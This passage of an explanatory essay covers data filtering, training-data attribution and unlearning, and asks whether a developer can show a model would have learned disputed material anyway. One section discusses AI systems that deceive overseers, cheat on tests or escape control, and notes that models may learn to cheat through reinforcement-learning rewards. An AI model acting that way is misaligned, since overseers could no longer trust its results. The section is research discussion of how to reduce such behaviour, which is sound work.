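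The evidence so far suggests that specialised facts fit the first column better and hacking fits the second. O'Brien and colleagues reduced biology knowledge to about chance without noticeable damage to general ability, and Rathi and Radford did much the same with medicine. Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability. But the comparison is uneven, because the first two removals covered all of training and Moonshot's seems to have covered only the end. The models also differed in size by a factor of several hundred or more. I would not be surprised to be wrong about either column.

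A developer can find out which column its case resembles by training small models at several settings of the filter, as Rathi and Radford did, and measuring both the hazardous ability and related harmless ones. If the hazardous score falls well before the harmless scores do, a wider filter is worth using. If the scores fall together, the hazardous and harmless abilities probably have the same sources. Someone still has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up, such as whether a request to forget bomb-making, an example from Yoon and colleagues, also covers ordinary chemistry.

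### Documents about AI systems misbehaving

Some researchers want to filter training data for a different reason, to change how a model tends to behave. Training data contains many discussions of AI systems that deceive people, cheat on tests or escape control. A model might learn methods from these discussions, such as how its overseers check its work. It might also learn that AI systems usually act this way, and then do the same. Researchers call the second possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

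Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe effective strategies for such misbehaviour, along with documents that encourage it. They think this might make a model less able and less inclined to misbehave, but they did not test this. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on measuring how much discussion of AI safety there is in popular training datasets, including discussion of how people test and control AI systems. The plan is to train models without this material and see how their behaviour changes.

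If the model trained without the documents cheated less, such an experiment would have to show whether that was because it didn't know how the tests worked or because it had less of a tendency to cheat. Describing the test in both models' prompts would help to tell these apart, much as the abstracts did for biology. If the difference in cheating then disappeared, it was probably due to a difference in knowledge.

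A model can also learn to misbehave without the documents. If it is rewarded for passing a test during reinforcement learning, and cheating is the easiest way to pass, it may learn to cheat without ever having read about it. The comparison should therefore test the models trained with and without the documents before and after reinforcement learning. If the gap between them is large before and close to zero after, that would mean the finished model would have learned the behaviour from its rewards anyway.

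Removing examples of bad behaviour may also have side effects. Rathi and Radford cite two earlier studies in which training on less toxic text made models less toxic but also harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests. They expected the same problem with medicine, but after training to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering applied the lesson to new questions better than the unfiltered model did. Perhaps a model only needs to recognise that a question is medical to refuse it, but must understand an insult to answer it well. If so, a model trained on no text about deception might be easy to train to avoid the subject but harder to train to recognise deception in its own work.

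## Can data attribution give the answer without retraining?

The evidence on books, biology papers and hacking came from training new models. A developer that receives a thousand complaints about one very large model can't afford a training run for each, and the people complaining usually can't afford even one. Data attribution is meant to estimate the counterfactual gap from the original training run, or sometimes from just the finished model and its data.

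In tests, the best methods now predict almost perfectly the effect of removing a random 1% of a model's fine-tuning data, which is used in the shorter training after the main stage. Disputed books are usually in the main-stage data, which those tests did not cover. Most methods also add up the separate effects of documents, so they can be very inaccurate when several documents teach the same thing. That is also when a developer is most likely to say that the model would have learned it anyway.

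### Turning a document down instead of removing it

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They estimate the effect of removing a document by calculating how the model would respond to a very small reduction in the document's training weight, then extrapolating linearly to zero weight. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation.

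Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on training example z, which measures how badly it predicts that example. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

This is the original training when ε = 0. Setting ε to −1/n has the same effect as removing z, because the extra term then cancels z's share of the average.

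At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each parameter. If ε changes, θ has to move to keep the equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss. It records how the slope for each parameter changes when any parameter moves. Multiplying by ε = −1/n gives the shift in the parameters from removing z, and multiplying that shift by the gradient of the measure f gives the change in f:

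f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The counterfactual gap subtracts in the other order, so it has the opposite sign.

Read from right to left, the formula starts with ∇L(z, θ*), the pull that z exerts on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts the removal of that pull into a change in the parameters, which is small where the other data constrains them tightly and large where it doesn't. ∇f converts that change into a change in the measure. The measure has to vary smoothly with the parameters, so researchers use something like the probability of the right answer instead of the share of questions a model gets right.

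A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose training picks the number that minimises half the average squared distance to 2, 4 and 9. That number is their mean, 5. H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the mean by −4/3, or about −1.33. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. With a thousand numbers instead of three, the formula would be off by 0.1%. The linear approximation works well for removing one example among many, but is less accurate for removing a large part of the data.

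### Why large networks break the formula

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum at which the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that this assumption usually fails for neural networks. Developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard fixes make H invertible but change what the formula estimates, so it no longer predicts the result of retraining without an example.

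Even a perfectly calculated influence function estimates only the effect of slightly changing a document's weight, while a developer needs to know the effect of removing the document or replacing it with a licensed substitute. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats reweighting, removal and replacement as three separate counterfactuals and warns that an estimate for one does not carry over to the others. Using the influence function to estimate removal assumes that the effect stays linear as the document's weight falls to zero, and estimating the effect of a substitute requires a different calculation.

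H is also far too large to compute. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would need about 15 quadrillion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate it. EK-FAC, which Grosse and co-workers applied to large language models in 2023, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. TRAK, from the same year, replaces each gradient with a short list of random combinations of its entries. It then treats the network as a simple regression on those lists, for which the removal formula works well, and can average the results over several trained models.

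These shortcuts still need a lot of storage. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRIF* that an earlier method stored 575 gigabytes of compressed gradients for GPT-2 and about 233,000 training examples. Their method compresses the gradients further, which let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Learning the effect from many small experiments

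Datamodels avoid gradients altogether. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's score, and fits a regression that predicts the score from which documents were in the subset. The 400 models that Zhang and colleagues trained on random quarters of their data could serve as the raw material for one. In the usual linear version, the predicted score is

b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_d x_d

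where xⱼ is 1 if the subset contains document j and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient cⱼ is the document's estimated effect, and it is the same whatever else is in the data.

That last feature causes trouble with the two newspaper articles, where the model scores 0.9 after training on either article or both, and 0.1 after training on neither. If each random subset keeps each article half the time, the regression gives both articles a coefficient of 0.4. It then predicts a score of 1.1 for a model trained on both, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.7 for a model trained on one, although the true score is 0.9. If the researcher instead chooses subsets that keep each article 90% of the time, both coefficients fall to 0.08, because when one article is missing, the other is nearly always present. The estimated effect of removing both is then 0.16, although the true effect is 0.8.

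A datamodel that multiplies terms together can get this right. In Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, the formula for interchangeable sources gives, for the two articles,

0.1 + 0.8 × [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)]

The bracket is 1 if at least one article is present and 0 if neither is. Heidari and colleagues tested such models on an arithmetic task with 24 groups of training data, some of which taught the same step. Doubling the number of training runs from 512 to 1,024 hardly helped the linear datamodel, because a sum can't match the bracket however much data it is fitted to. With 1,024 runs, their best model's error was 89% lower than the linear datamodel's. When they removed every source for one step, it was about half the linear datamodel's.

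This is encouraging for predicting joint removals, but the method still requires training the 1,024 models. It would suit a developer who can use small models and has a few dozen sources to compare, such as publishers or websites, but not one with billions of separate documents.

### Following the training run backwards

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows how to calculate the influence function without assuming that training reached a minimum. Training is a long chain of small updates, each of which depends on the weights of the examples in it. The method, also called MAGIC, starts from the measure at the end of training and works back through the chain, adding up how much a small change in each example's weight at each step would have altered that measure. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example.

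MAGIC calculates exactly how a tiny change in the weight of training data affects the model, but it estimates the effect of removing data by extrapolating linearly from that change. Its predictions therefore get worse as the share of data removed grows towards 20%.

It also needs a training process in which small changes in weight have steady effects, and many standard processes don't meet that condition. A simple fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the calculation ignores whatever the model learned in those steps. The method also requires the intermediate states of the training run, so an outsider who has only the final parameters of a model such as Llama cannot apply it to the original training.

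MAGIC is meant to replace retraining, but according to Ilyas and Engstrom, each measure takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. A developer who wants to test one book on one measure would do better to retrain. MAGIC saves computation when many documents might affect the same measure, which is closer to the safety body's situation than to the authors'. The safety body has one score for dangerous knowledge and wants to know which of millions of documents raised it. A thousand authors would each want a measure about their own book, and each measure would need a separate backward pass.

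Several measures can share a pass, but the estimates become less accurate. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, fine-tuned a model with 92 million parameters on short stories and estimated the training data's influence on 500 predictions. With a separate pass for each prediction, the estimates had a correlation of 0.995 with the results of actual retraining. With 100 passes for all 500 predictions, their best method reached 0.55, and with 50 passes it reached 0.39.

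### How predictions compare with retraining

Those correlations come from a standard test called the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove many random subsets of the data, retrain the model each time, and check how well the method predicted the order of the results. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on four methods in *Bergson*, using the same fine-tuned GPT-2 model and 400 retrained copies. SOURCE, which is related to MAGIC but takes less compute, divides training into a few segments. TrackStar is an influence-function method built for very large collections. The table also includes Ilyas and Engstrom's result for Google's Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and a test in which Li and colleagues removed single examples.

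| Method | Model | What the test removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Random subsets | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Random subsets | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Random subsets | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Random subsets | 0.18 |
| LoRIF | GPT-2 | Single examples, averaged over 50 seeds | 0.40 |

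The attribution methods that scale best to large collections are the worst at predicting the result of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom found that two of them, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A method could rank a thousand documents perfectly and still underestimate every effect by a factor of a hundred, and then its predictions couldn't support a claim that a gap is close to zero. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, but those of TRAK and EK-FAC were the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

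Even a near-perfect score is little evidence that a method handles redundancy correctly. If a test removes a random 1% of the data, the chance that it removes both of two duplicate articles is one in 10,000. The chance that this happens even once in 400 such tests is about 4%. A method that is completely wrong about the effect of removing both could therefore score 0.99.

Heo and colleagues made the test harder by removing groups of similar examples. Adding up separate influences tends to underestimate the effect of removing such a group, so they added a term for each pair of examples that measures whether the two change the model in similar ways. This improved the correlation between predicted effects and the results of retraining in all six of their settings, by as much as 0.67. But the largest network in that comparison was a small image classifier, and pairwise terms may not be enough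 to predict the effect of removing a fact that appears in 40 documents.

Retraining models of 7 and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues trained each model for one more step on the examples their method ranked highest and checked whether it became more likely to give the answer in question. This is a reasonable check on a ranking, but it measures the effect of seeing a document again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. They also note that nobody has yet validated their approach on the full data from the main stage of training.

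### Does a high score pick out the right documents?

Sindlinger and colleagues did study the main stage, with GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact linking two names, and trained a second model on the rest to confirm that the original had learned the property from those sentences. Then they checked whether three influence methods identified those sentences. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the property.

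Earlier work on facts had similar results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. In another study, an ordinary keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding documents that stated a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports that redundancy makes attribution methods worse at this kind of search.

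These results don't prove that the rankings are wrong, because a document can influence the model's answer without stating the fact, for instance by teaching the model what kind of answer fits the question. But they do mean that a developer can't conclude that the disputed book played no part just because it isn't among the 500 highest-scoring documents.

Removing the highest-ranked documents is a more direct check. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Coalson and co-workers, who used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top 10% of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The method had given high scores to common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as to toxic passages. When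 the researchers scored individual tokens and penalised about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

Quirke and colleagues had more success with biology. They fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, mostly on hazardous papers, and used MAGIC to score every token. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the hazardous questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The top-ranked tokens clearly mattered, although this was also a fine-tuning experiment.

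### Why a share of the credit is a different answer

Some attribution methods try to divide credit fairly instead of predicting a removal. The best known uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the disputed documents to the training data one at a time, in some order, and retraining after each addition. A document's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when it joins, over all possible orders:

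φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of documents that come before document i, and v(P) is the score after training on P and the undisputed data. Whichever of the two articles comes first raises the score by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.4. The values always add up to the total effect, in this case 0.8.

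The Shapley value of 0.4 doesn't match the result of any training run. Removing one article doesn't change the score, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. Worse, an article can have the same Shapley value whatever the result of the learned-anyway test. The invented scores below illustrate this with three pairs of articles whose effects combine in different ways.

| How the articles combine | Score with neither | With one | With both | Fall if one is removed | Shapley value of each |
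|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each adds something separate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The model needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In the first row, a developer could truthfully tell the owner of one article that the model would have learned the fact without it, but in the third row that would be false. Someone who knew only the Shapley values could not tell the rows apart.

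A court might still want Shapley values when it has to divide a sum of money, because they avoid two problems with paying each owner for the effect of removing her article alone. Under that rule, the owners in the first row would get nothing, although together their articles account for the whole 0.8. In the third row, the court would pay for the same 0.8 twice.

Shapley values have their own problems, though. Adding a third interchangeable copy lowers each copy's value to about 0.27, so an owner with two of the three copies gets two thirds of the total. And if the developer had a licence for the second article, the first would still get 0.4, because in half of the orders it is added before the licensed article. To avoid this, a court would have to include the licensed article in every training set it considers, which lowers the first article's value to 0.

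Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for large collections. Quirke and colleagues point out that they require a training run for every possible subset, which means more than a million runs for only 20 documents. Estimates from a sample of subsets need fewer runs, but their accuracy depends on how well the sample captures redundancy among the documents.

### One model or the average of many

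The random variation between training runs can be much larger than the effect of removing a single document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows this with a small network trained on data about concrete. The correlation between its predictions for single removals and the results from individual retrained models is close to 0. Small differences between the removals appear after averaging over a very large number of runs, and the method predicts them fairly well.

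Detecting one document's effect by retraining can take hundreds of runs. Suppose a document raises a score by 0.01 on average, and the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher would need about 200 runs with the document and 200 without it for the effect to be twice the standard error of the difference between the two averages. A developer who trains one model each way and sees no difference has learned almost nothing about whether the document has an effect of that size.

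Ilyas and Engstrom remove the random variation between training runs by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then ask how this particular model would have turned out without the document, rather than how such models would turn out on average. MAGIC's scores are so high partly because no random variation is left to cause errors in its predictions.

An author may well care about the particular model, because that is the one the developer sells. But the developer is making a claim about what training without her book would generally produce, and a result that holds for only one random seed is weak support for that claim. A developer can combine the two approaches by repeating the single-model calculation for several seeds and averaging the results, though each repetition requires another training run and another backward pass.

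### Unlearning towards a predicted model

If attribution can predict how the retrained model would behave, a developer might adjust the original model to match the prediction instead of retraining. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev et al., 2024) proposed this method, called datamodel matching. A datamodel first predicts the outputs of a model trained without the forget set. The developer then fine-tunes the original model until its outputs are close to those predictions, so the aim is untraining.

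The result can only be as good as the prediction. In the case of the two articles, a linear datamodel fitted on half-sized subsets predicts a score of 0.7 without the first article, but a retrained model would score 0.9. Fine-tuning towards 0.7 would remove knowledge that the model would have had anyway. If the developer then presented the lower score as evidence of the article's contribution, it would be mistaking the datamodel's error for the article's effect.

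Ilyas and Engstrom suggest near-perfect unlearning as a use for MAGIC. Its more accurate predictions would help, but it needs a backward pass for each measure, so setting targets for thousands of outputs would take a lot of compute. Other researchers have recently used attribution to choose what to delete and then retrained the model. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jaburi and co-workers of models that had picked up broadly bad behaviour from fine-tuning. Removing the examples that attribution identified as responsible reduced the behaviour at least as much as removing those flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text. Because this approach ends with retraining, it also tests the attribution.

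### Choosing which removals to test

Attribution is most useful for choosing which retraining experiments to run when only a few are possible. *Rewriting History* (2025) retrained models after replacing documents that a search had found relevant to certain questions. Average accuracy on those questions fell in every version of the experiment, and it fell more when the documents were found by keyword search than by a search based on learned representations of the text. The paper suggests that influence functions could also help choose the documents.

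A developer responding to an author's removal demand could combine these tools. A keyword search would find copies, quotations and summaries of the book, and attribution might find other documents that influenced the model but don't share the book's wording. The developer would then group the documents that teach the same thing and train small models that leave out the book, all unlicensed copies, or the whole group. The developer could test claims about unrelated books in the same training run, as in the experiments of Bordt and Pawelczyk.

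A high score for the disputed book is a good reason to run the test, and a developer who has seen one should not claim, without running it, that the book made no difference. A low score is much harder to interpret. The rest of the data may teach the same thing, the model may never have learned it, or the attribution method may have failed. Only the first explanation supports the developer's reply. Testing the original model can rule out the second, but distinguishing the first from the third requires a model trained without the book.

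## What does fast relearning after unlearning show?

Another shortcut is for the developer to take the finished model, unlearn the disputed material, train the model a little further and check whether the knowledge returns. It often does. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an experiment by Łucki and co-workers with the WMDP biology questions. The original model answered 64.4% of them correctly, and the unlearned model only 29.9%. After further training on just five examples from the data the researchers wanted it to keep, the unlearned model answered 62.4% correctly.

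Relearning is the return of removed content or ability after a little further training. Some people conclude from a fast return that the unlearning only hid the knowledge, and that what the disputed data left in the parameters helped it return quickly. Others conclude that the material is easy to learn because of what the model learned from its other data, so the model would have learned it anyway. A fast return in a single model is consistent with both explanations.

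### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

To tell the two apart, a researcher can give the same further training to a control, which is a model that never trained on the disputed data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, see the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring how long relearning takes. The retrained model supplies one:

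relearning ratio = training the unlearned model needs ÷ training the control needs

Relearning can be measured in steps or tokens, but both models have to reach the same score. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar measure, the Anamnesis Index. A value near 1 suggests that the unlearning worked, and a value well below 1 suggests that some information remains.

Suppose that a developer unlearns a book, then trains both models on it until they answer 80% of a set of questions correctly. These are invented results for three different books:

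| Pattern | Steps for the unlearned model | Steps for the control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast in the unlearned model only | 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Fast in both | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Slow in both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If the unlearned model learns the material quickly and the control does not, the unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it. This pattern also counts against the developer's reply, because the control would have reached 80% with little or no further training if other sources had taught it the book's contents.

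If both models learn the material quickly, the remaining data makes it easy to learn, and fast relearning is not evidence of a leftover trace. If both learn it slowly, the unlearning probably worked, and the book mattered because the remaining data is a poor substitute for it.

The ratio can be the same whether both models learn the material quickly or both learn it slowly, so a developer should report the control's time as well. What counts as fast depends on the material, so one sensible comparison is the time the control takes to learn a similar book that neither model has seen.

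### Facts that the further training cannot teach

If a model recalls the disputed book after being trained on it again, it is hard to tell whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the book anew. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by unlearning a set of unrelated facts, training the model again on some of them and testing it on the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help you work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If training on the first fact brings back the second, the model must have retained the second after unlearning.

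They define removal in the same spirit. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the parameters after a successful unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, let θ be the trained parameters, U the unlearning method and Y the correct answer. Removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

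Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, including RMU, which disrupts the model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For knowledge from the main stage of training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining. With RMU, much of the knowledge of historical dates returned even when the unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on other subjects to 25%, the level of guessing.

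The 88% includes lucky guesses, because each question had four options. If the original model scored 80%, random guessing would give a recovery rate of about 31%, which is far below 88%.

Deeb and Roger also ran a control with random birth years for invented people. They trained a model that had never seen any of these birth years on some of them, and it scored at most 31.2% on questions about the rest, so learning some birth years helped very little with the others. They then fine-tuned a model on all the birth years and applied unlearning methods to remove them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods.

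Facts from a short final stage of training may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the main stage, where disputed books usually are. This result was sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an earlier version, a few invented people shared a name, and the birthdays came back after unlearning. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of the birthdays no longer came back.

Failing to recover the facts doesn't prove they are gone, since each might still be hidden in a different place in the model. The method also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

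### When the test itself teaches the answers

Relearning experiments often rely on the assumption that the further training contains no direct information about the test questions. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an early study of the subject, states this assumption openly. Feng and colleagues show how it can fail. They trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100 to 500 questions from TOFU, a popular set of questions about invented authors, and its accuracy on the rest improved significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not already have contained the answers and must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. Without this control, a researcher could easily have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

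Deeb and Roger ran their never-trained control only on the birthdays, because every version of Llama 3 was trained on text about the twentieth century. Their 88% figure therefore depends on how independent the other questions are.

The format of the test also affects how much accuracy seems to return. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models tended to regain their accuracy when they only had to choose a letter from A to D. When they compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead, some models recovered much less. Part of a fast recovery may just be the model getting used to multiple-choice questions again.

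*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tests whether a model relearns faster merely because it has practised the question before. The model relearned earlier associations faster than it learned new ones, but practising the same question with a wrong answer gave it no advantage in learning the right one. The advantage came from having learned the particular answer, as we would expect if a trace of the earlier training remained.

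### Training on the retained data alone

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) had a better control because it used small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain. One forget set contained 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. After the models had unlearned these pictures, the researchers trained them further on only the retained data, which included none of the 500.

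With several unlearning methods, further training on the retained data raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model, which served as the control, got the same further training and stayed just below 50%. The retained data therefore could not have taught the models these pictures, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

The result was quite different for typical aeroplanes. The retrained model recognised nearly all of them before any further training, and the unlearned models behaved similarly. The developer's reply is true in this case, and the retrained model's starting score is enough to show this. A random selection of pictures gave a similar result because most pictures are typical.

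Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the methods most prone to relearning had barely changed the original model's parameters. Methods that changed the parameters more resisted relearning better, but the resulting models were less accurate on new pictures.

A model that quickly relearns what it had unlearned can also be badly damaged in other ways. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models that had unlearned a class of images were trained again on five examples of it. Two methods produced models that recovered sooner than the retrained controls and still worked well on other images. A third method's model recovered within four or five passes through the data, but its accuracy on the other classes was 0%, so its fast recovery is weak evidence about models that anyone would use.

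Training a language model on harmless text can also bring back removed content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this more to similar sentence structure than to a shared topic, so a developer can't prevent it just by keeping the subject out of later training data.

### The same answers, but a faster return

A language model can behave almost exactly like the control and still relearn faster. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained the original model, which had 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the control on only the English. They then trained the original model to imitate the control's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable.

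When both models trained on Korean again, the imitator learned it much faster than the control. The same happened in an arithmetic experiment, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

Yoon and colleagues' definition of unlearning lets a developer measure closeness to the retrained model in either parameters or behaviour. The imitator would pass a test of behaviour, even though its parameters still held something that made Korean easy to recover. An author who only wants the model to stop reproducing her book might accept that, but a safety body should not accept it for a model with public weights.

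Studies of larger removals have measured the difference. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything, while a control trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Rathi and Radford made a similar comparison for medicine, with models of 1.8 billion parameters.

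| Study | What the control's training left out | Relearning ratio for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles | 0.15 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Also medicine, chemistry and earth science | 0.14 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical documents | 0.67 |
| Rathi and Radford | Individual medical words | 0.08 |

RMU looks much worse in the last row than in the row above, although the unlearned model is the same in both. Filtering out whole documents leaves medical sentences in other articles, so the control trained on what remains starts with more medical knowledge and catches up sooner. The choice of control therefore needs as much care here as the choice of alternative training run.

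### How removal can last

Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the control. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the control did. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it seems to pass on the first model's behavior but not its hidden abilities.

A developer normally has no control to imitate, so the researchers distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The new models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

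new parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + αβ × random noise

Distillation then repaired the damage. Setting α to 0 changes nothing, while setting both α and β to 1 amounts to starting from scratch. At its strongest setting, this method made the model as resistant to relearning as full retraining did, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, which would help when nobody can list every document on a subject.

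The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. The model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data.

A distilled model still differs from a retrained one, because its teacher trained on the disputed data. If the teacher kept a general skill it gained from that data, its outputs could pass that skill to the distilled model. In the mathematics case, distillation might remove hidden traces of the disputed solutions but preserve the improvement they caused.

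Shilov and colleagues plan for removal before training starts. They reserve a small part of the network for biology, let text labelled as biology change only that part, and delete it at the end. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the model with the strictest filter. Filtering gives similarly lasting results, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their biology models. Neither approach helps a developer whose model is already trained.

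### Slow relearning without absence

An unlearned model can also relearn more slowly than the control. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them in occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, about one-twentieth as many.

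Training the first model on the documents in reverse made it harder to teach, but it didn't necessarily contain less medical knowledge than a model that had never seen them. A ratio far above 1 is evidence of added resistance to relearning, which a safety body may welcome, but not that the model matches a retrained one.

An unlearned model can relearn more or less than a retrained control, depending on the data. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with retrained controls after the same brief relearning. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the control did for handwritten digits, but more for celebrity faces.

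The filtered model caught up after training on 0.10 million more tokens, about 0.0005% of the roughly 20 billion it had already trained on. Some of this quick gain may have come from learning how medical papers are written, because the measure was how well the model predicts such papers. The result therefore doesn't prove that medicine is easy to learn from everything else.

### What the original training would have taught

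Suppose one disputed document contains a private phone number that appears nowhere else. A large model may memorize a number after seeing it a few times, so the unlearned model and the control might both learn it within ten steps. This is the "fast in both" pattern, with a ratio of 1. Yet the retrained model would never have known the number, because its data didn't include it.

Relearning shows what a model can pick up once someone supplies the material again, while the learned-anyway test is about what the original training run would have taught without the disputed data. The control's score before any further training measures that directly, as it did for the typical aeroplanes. A developer with a proper control therefore doesn't need a relearning experiment to defend its reply, though it may need one to find out whether its unlearning left traces.

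Further training on undisputed data alone comes closer to testing the developer's claim. If the control learns the material this way, the remaining data can teach it, and a developer might offer the result as proof. But the further training would have to resemble the original run, because a model could learn things from chemistry documents concentrated at the end of training that it would not have learned from the same documents scattered among trillions of other tokens.

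The safety body has reason to care about relearning speed whatever its cause. If a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can restore a dangerous ability in an afternoon, it matters little that the model never saw the hazardous papers. The author needs to compare the unlearned model with the control, a model that never saw her book. If the unlearned model relearns the book far faster, the book still influences the model, even if the model no longer quotes it.

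## Can a developer prove it, and who should bear the burden?

The learned-anyway test requires a model trained without the disputed data, and usually only the developer can train one, because it holds the data, the logs and the computers. An author who is told that the retrained model can still describe her plot has to trust that the developer left her book out. The developer might have carelessly missed a second scan of the book or dishonestly added a summary of every chapter.

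### What the finished model cannot show

The one-parameter model that learned the average of 2, 4 and 9 ended at 5, but training it on 3, 5 and 7 would also have given 5. Someone who sees only the final parameter can't tell whether the developer trained on the 9.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same holds for neural networks, because different data can lead to the same parameters, or weights. They compare a model to a Lego castle built from blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants hers back, the builder can give her the other friend's unused block and leave the castle intact. A builder who is good at painting can do this even if the blocks were different.

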